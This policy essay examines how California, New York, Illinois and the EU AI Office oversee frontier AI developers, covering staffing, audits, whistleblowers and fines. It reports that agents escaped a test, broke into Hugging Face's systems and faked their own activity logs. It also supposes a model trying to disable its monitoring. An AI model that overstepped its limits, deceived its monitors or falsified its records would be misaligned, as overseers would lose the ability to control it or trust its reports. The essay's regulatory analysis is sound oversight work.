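California also splits reading and enforcement between two agencies. Officials at the Office of Emergency Services read the internal-use summaries, but the power to sue belongs to the attorney general, who doesn't automatically receive them. Someone at the Office therefore has to recognise that a passage matters before the attorney general can act on it.

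SB 53 requires the Office to also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The 311 calls suggest a simple way to test that system. An auditor could submit a dozen trial reports and count how many reach someone who understands them.

New York's office begins work under the RAISE Act on 1 January 2027, so it has no record yet. Its parent department is used to examining and continuously supervising private companies, which is closer to this work than responding to complaints. Bank examiners know how to question a company's internal controls, but they will need other specialists to judge whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was hard enough.

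According to the published figures, the AI Office is the best staffed of these regulators. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that most members of the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Cybersecurity experts may not be equipped to judge claims about pathogens or about models that hide their abilities.

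The Office's powers, which are backed by fines, are also much stronger than those of its American counterparts. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to compel any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If the documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who can obtain access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require a provider to add safeguards or even withdraw the model.

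The Office made its first information requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to compel answers. Christoph had argued in May that requests to every signatory would create a routine baseline and expose gaps before companies came to see those gaps as acceptable. An office that waited for a visible failure would be relying on outsiders to raise the alarm, as New York City's department did.

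Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect, and later cases against companies including TikTok and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously, though this is his judgement rather than a measured effect. He also points out that the platform team was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases.

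Christoph considers the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the current safety unit, though staff in other units may do some of this work. The Office's staff may also have more to supervise. Under the draft amendments to the AI Act that Christoph described, the Office would supervise AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems on very large online platforms.

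### An estimate of the workload

A rough calculation shows how the work of reading frontier documents compares with that of reading bias audits. It assumes a state has eight large frontier developers, which each produce 11 documents a year: two versions of the safety framework, four transparency reports, four internal-use summaries and one incident report. The total is 88 documents a year. If the state has five specialists who each work 220 days a year, each specialist would read about 18 documents and have 12.5 working days for each one.

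Whether 12.5 days is enough depends on how long a careful reading takes. The reading times in this table are also assumptions:

| Document | Number per year | Days to read each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 16 | 15 | 240 |
| Transparency report | 32 | 20 | 640 |
| Internal-use summary | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| Incident report | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| **All** | **88** | | **1,280** |

The state would need 5.8 specialists, slightly more than it has, to compare each document with the developer's framework and earlier reports, write questions and read the answers. If the state also repeated the main tests for each of the 32 releases, and each release occupied three people for four weeks, testing would take another 1,920 days of staff time and raise the total to between 14 and 15 specialists.

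Suppose a city has 5,000 deployers and each publishes one bias audit summary a year. Five specialists would each have 1,000 summaries to check. Recalculating the ratios and checking the auditor, the date and the posting might take two hours per summary, or 1,250 eight-hour days in all. The city would need 5.7 specialists, almost exactly as many as the state needs to read its documents, although the city receives 57 times as many documents.

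The two figures happen to be nearly equal under these assumptions. If officials could read the frontier documents in half the time, the state would need only 2.9 specialists. But the comparison shows that the number of firms or documents is a poor guide to how many staff an agency needs, because the time per document can differ as much as the counts do.

By the same method, the AI Office looks better placed. Its computing threshold is lower, so this estimate assumes 15 providers, each sending eight documents a year. Each of 40 staff would then have three of the 120 documents to read, with about 73 working days for each. But these staff also write guidance, deal with companies that haven't signed the Code and prepare cases. If they spent half their time on documents, they would have about 37 days for each, which is still enough for some testing.

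### Where fewer firms help

Missing documents are much easier to notice when there are only a few firms to check. At half an hour per website, officials would need 2,500 hours to search for bias audits from 5,000 employers, but only four hours to search for frameworks from eight frontier developers. New York City depended on complaints from people who couldn't see the violation, so its experience is a weak guide to overseeing the largest frontier developers.

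Officials who supervise a few firms can also get to know them. An official who reads four internal-use summaries a year from the same developer may notice that a test has disappeared or that familiar wording has become vaguer. But an official who deals constantly with one company's staff may come to share their view of what is reasonable.

Understanding a document is harder for a frontier regulator than it was for New York City's department. Anyone with a calculator can check an impact ratio against the selection rates. But if a developer reports that its model never tried to disable its monitoring in 500 test sessions, the regulator has to know that this result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. If staff run 100,000 sessions a day with the model, it could be trying to disable its monitoring in up to about 600 of them.

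An official who understood the statistics would still have to ask the developer how closely the test resembled real work, what tools the model had, and whether it could detect that it was being tested. New York City's department missed problems in documents whose main figures an outsider could recalculate, so there is little reason to expect an unprepared agency to do better with a frontier developer's test results.

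Regulators also compete with the companies for staff. According to the author notes in Ziosi and colleagues' paper, one of the 17 people in its writing and advisory groups has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, both of which publish safety frameworks. Three moves prove little about the market for AI experts. But a team of five that lost two people would lose 40 per cent of its capacity, and perhaps everyone who understood one type of test.

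The main cause of the failure in New York City therefore seems like it could also affect frontier regulators. The department failed even though it had only a few dozen documents to read. Frontier regulators can avoid the same result if they hire people who understand the tests and make them responsible for reading the documents closely. The AI Office has gone furthest towards this, though its staff numbers alone don't show how well it reads what it receives.

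### Fees, shared tests and outside experts

New York's fees could solve the problem Mayuga described, of a new law without new money. Suppose the state's office employed 20 specialists at $300,000 each, including pensions and equipment. Split equally among eight developers, the $6 million cost would be $750,000 each, or 0.15 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. By comparison, the initial budget of New York City's new analytics division is about $111,000 per person.

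Fees don't ensure that officials use their resources well, and civil service pay rules may stop a regulator from offering competitive salaries even when it has the money. With only eight companies paying, each would also fund a noticeable share of the regulator's budget, which could give it leverage. Legislators could limit that leverage by fixing the fee in law, so that companies couldn't bargain over it while the regulator was examining them.

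Regulators could save more time by sharing tests. A frontier developer usually sells much the same model in California, New York and Europe, so one good evaluation could serve all three regulators. On the assumptions above, testing 32 releases separately would take them 5,760 working days a year in total, while testing each release once would take 1,920. The difference is a year's work for more than 17 full-time specialists. The saving would be smaller if the versions differed or the regulators needed answers to different questions.

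Christoph reports that an international network that includes the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea is working on common ways to evaluate models and common standards for documenting them. If the network succeeds, regulators will find it easier to interpret reports written for other jurisdictions. State regulators may need separate arrangements to take part.

Confidentiality rules could make it harder for regulators to get outside help with what they receive. California, for example, limits internal-use summaries to people with a need to know, which makes it harder to show one to an outside expert. The state might still get useful help by sending an expert a general question, such as how many sessions a company needs to test before it can claim that a behaviour is rare.

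Government testing institutes have some of the expertise that regulators lack, as the British and American tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters showed. But those tests relied on access that the companies gave voluntarily. The AI Office can compel access, though Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. If the same small group works for companies, institutes and regulators, conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid.

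Officials in New York City didn't use the help available to them, which suggests that regulators shouldn't leave consultation to each official's discretion. For example, California could require an outside technical opinion whenever an internal-use summary reports that a model has crossed one of the developer's danger thresholds. It should also send experts a random sample of the other summaries, because reviewing only those that report danger would miss companies whose tests were too weak to find any.

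## Checking documents against conduct

Even an expert reading closely can't tell from a summary whether the company did what it describes. Someone has to check the document against the company's records, its systems or what its staff say.

Hiring tools are the easy case. Say 500 men and 500 women apply to an employer in New York City, and its tool passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rates are 40 and 28 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 divided by 0.40, or 0.70, below the "four-fifths" (0.8) rule of thumb. The city's Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio, but not to reduce the disparity.

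Anyone can repeat the division, but the counts behind it are harder to check. If the employer's data left out 90 of the women the tool rejected, the women's rate would appear to be 140 out of 410, or 34 per cent, and the ratio would rise to 0.85. A reader of the published summary would see nothing wrong, but an auditor who compared the data with the employer's list of applications would find 90 people missing.

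### What an auditor can establish about a frontier developer

An auditor can check a frontier developer's records in much the same way. In the earlier example, testers made 1,000 attempts to get past a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens, and 12 succeeded. Assume that the company's framework requires this test before every release, forbids the release if more than 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and names an executive who must approve the decision. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe four kinds of information that a reviewer could use:

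| Information | Examples | What it could establish about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents, organisation charts | An executive has the authority to block the release |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | She received the test results before she approved it |
| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | The testers followed the procedure in practice |
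| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | The filter in the released model is the one they tested |

The auditor could check a random sample instead of rereading all 1,000 attempts. If the company had recorded 20 of them wrongly, checking 100 at random would give the auditor an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

With 12 successes, the auditor would find that the company had complied with a limit of 2 per cent but breached a limit of 1 per cent. Neither finding would establish how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, because the company chose the limit itself and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the limit against an observed rate. Homewood and colleagues call this check a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework is good enough for the risks. An adequacy reviewer could challenge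 the 2 per cent limit, but would have to rely on tests and expert judgement, as the company did.

Even a compliance review is of limited use when commitments are vague. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 framework in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such commitments could become box-ticking, and suggest that companies specify when they will consult experts.

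### Who hires the checker

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but not to hire an auditor. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate auditors without requiring any company to use one. Homewood and colleagues propose reviews that companies would commission voluntarily.

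Under all of these arrangements, the company under review can pay the reviewer, as employers do for bias audits:

| Check | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit in New York City | Employer | Data on the tool's results | The public, in summary |
| Illinois audit | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The public and two state offices, with redactions |
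| Audit by an organisation designated under SB 813 | Whoever commissions it; the assessed company may pay | A matter for agreement | A matter for agreement |
| Voluntary compliance review | Developer | Ranges from public documents to code | Ranges from the company alone to the public |

The Illinois law offers some protection against an auditor who favors the developer. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may impose security measures on this access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, lists measures such as restricting note-taking and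 copying, and requiring that material be read on the company's premises.

Under the amendment, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law and the reason for it. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to implement the framework. Levi and colleagues report that the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Some New York employers paid for a bias audit and declined to post it. An Illinois developer that withheld its report would be much easier to catch, because officials would know that one was due.

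Those officials may still learn less than the auditor. The amendment entitles them to a redacted copy of the report, and the developer can make the permitted redactions even when officials request access to it. If a crucial paragraph is redacted, they may have to open an investigation to read it.

An auditor might also have no duty to check whether the developer reported every incident. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering the section of the law on safety frameworks, and the amendment puts incident reporting in a different section. The framework does have to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Levi and colleagues describe the audit's scope more broadly, as the Act's obligations.

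An annual audit can also find a problem too late. A developer could release a model in February and learn in December that it had skipped a required test, when the finding would mainly help with the next model. The amendment gives the auditor no power to stop a release.

California's SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as "independent verification organisations". The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation must report every year on its methods, and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The law doesn't require the organisation to publish or file what it finds about any company.

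A company might pay for one of these audits to strengthen its position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not address the audit's findings, so courts will have to decide how much credit a company deserves for an audit that found problems.

AB 1405 regulates who may sell audits of compliance with California law. From January 2029 auditors must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.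 An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job the day after signing the report, which makes a favourable report harder to trust.

No single type of firm is well suited to this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews and handling secrets, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so one arrangement they suggest combines the two. Homewood and colleagues' affiliations include METR, which could gain work from this proposal.

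A small market makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. A specialist firm that audits two developers could lose half its audit income if one of them leaves. Homewood and colleagues expect small auditors to feel this pressure most, though auditors also have a reputation to protect. They recommend avoiding reviewers that sell the developer other services, such as model evaluations. But because there are few qualified evaluators, this would rule out some of the people who know the models best.

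The weakest version of the proposal would add little. An accounting firm would read public documents and organisation charts, and the developer would announce that it had been reviewed. In the most comprehensive version, reviewers would also interview staff and examine technical systems, the public would get a summary, and the developer would delay some actions until it complied in key areas. The case that reviews would improve compliance rests mainly on research in other industries, which has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

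OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigate the Hugging Face breach, but on narrow terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running AI models, and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer, although none of this proves that their findings were biased.

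Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company continuously, might have noticed the activity in May. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. These promises are voluntary, and unless a law or contract settles the terms, each company can decide who the evaluators are, who pays them, what they may see and whom they may tell.

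### Employees who report problems

Employees may notice a problem months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because a company can create such a danger without breaking its own framework.

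California gave these employees fairly strong protections. A large frontier developer must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except those the employee has accused. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and need only prove that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

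Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law's definition of a covered employee supports the criticism about eligibility. An engineer who maintains the computers used for testing might notice that a supposedly isolated model can reach the internet. The new protection may not cover her unless her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

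She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed that the company had broken a law. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to isolate models during tests. If the company hadn't promised to do so in its framework either, she might have found a serious danger but no violation. Extending SB 53's protection to everyone who works on frontier models would cover her, though it would probably also bring more mistaken reports.

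SB 53 does not specifically protect either group for going to a journalist. New York's Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, while Illinois included some. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed, which should give some idea how often employees use the law.

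### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the law

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public documents the law requires were of little use for detecting this. Any internal-use summary that mentioned the risk would have been confidential, so that left only the incident report.

The state said no report was due. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside both the disclosure and enforcement rules.

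Snow's conclusion depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, and a breach of a company's computers ordinarily causes none of these. The legislature chose these requirements, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

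It is harder to judge whether the fourth category applies, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and this looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but the category excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer.

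The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to prove. The state could argue that the agents' ability to attack a company without human oversight showed a greater risk of a much larger attack. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company is far from causing a catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the law, but not the only one.

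Even under a wider definition, incident reporting would depend on monitoring. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a company that isn't watching its models closely can miss one. SB 53 leaves the company to decide how much monitoring to do. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, citing public reports that the company had not realised its agents were responsible for the intrusion until Hugging Face detected it and told the FBI.

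The 15 attorneys general came from states without frontier laws like California's, and relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including its policies for safe testing and any concerns staff had raised about safeguards. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop this type of test until it could show it had the risks under control. They threatened action in their letter but imposed no penalty. If the law had required OpenAI to file its plan for securing such tests, officials could have immediately compared the plan with what happened.

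California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation before he sued OpenAI, mainly under laws other than SB 53. SB 53 doesn't prevent such a suit, because its duties add to those in other laws. Its penalty for failing to follow a framework could also apply to a breach like this one, even when no incident report is due, but only if the framework contained a relevant promise.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, but an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without compromising confidential data would not. Nor would an agent that disabled its own developer's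 monitoring, unless it also threatened a third party.

OpenAI had strongly opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode teased the company about this history but welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI benefits from telling people how capable its unreleased models are. Even if the proposal is self-serving, it may fill a gap that a state official had identified.

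Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He has an interest in defending the bill and is running for Congress partly on his AI safety record. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have examined the right test environment in time.

The legislature did not adopt OpenAI's change before its session ended in August. In November, Newsom's administration recommended a 48-hour reporting deadline, but that would have made little difference in July unless legislators had also changed which incidents count.

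### What a violation costs

The maximum penalties differ widely even for companies of the same size. This table compares them for a firm whose revenue is just above $500 million:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% |
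| Local Law 144 | $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500 | 0.0001%, then up to 0.0003% |

For this firm, 3 per cent of turnover is about $15 million, so the EU limit is €15 million as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same fine equals 26 minutes of revenue, while 3 per cent is $600 million, which is still 11 days' revenue.

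Local Law 144 counts each day of a breach separately, so fines can build up. A year at the maximum rate comes to more than half of the $1 million limit for a single violation of California's SB 53. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count a continuing breach. If a developer operates a model for 100 days without a safeguard its framework requires, its maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million, depending on whether a court treats each day as a new violation.

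SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report or report an incident does not face them.

These amounts may be too low to change an expensive decision. If delaying a release by a month would cost the firm $10 million, a $1 million fine would be cheaper even if the firm were certain to pay it. New York's original Act set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster, before the amendment cut both by 90 per cent. The EU's maximum fine would exceed the cost of the delay if the firm were certain to pay it, but if the firm saw only a 50 per cent chance of paying, the expected fine would be less than the cost of the delay.

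Reputation may add to the pressure, particularly once Illinois audits are public and customers can compare them. Publicity in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex made OpenAI explain how it read its own framework, although the company did not withdraw the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and called for a stronger law. Concern about its reputation may have contributed, as may the investigations and its own worries about safety, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

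Large customers could use procurement to make up for low fines. A bank that sends sensitive data to a model could refuse to renew a $5 million contract until it had seen a satisfactory audit report, and losing the contract would cost the developer more than California's maximum fine for one violation. SB 53 doesn't bar violators from state contracts. Federal procurement could weaken the law, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

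Liability could raise the cost the most, since damages for a serious accident could far exceed any of these American fines. New York's Act doesn't give private individuals a right to sue over violations. California's doesn't expressly address this, Wilson Sonsini notes, though only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it. People who suffer harm may still be able to sue under other laws and use the developer's documents as evidence. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review could help establish negligence if it showed that a company knew of a danger and did nothing. That gives companies a reason to fix what reviewers find, but also to avoid voluntary reviews. From 2028, large frontier developers covered by the Illinois law won't be able to avoid the annual audit.
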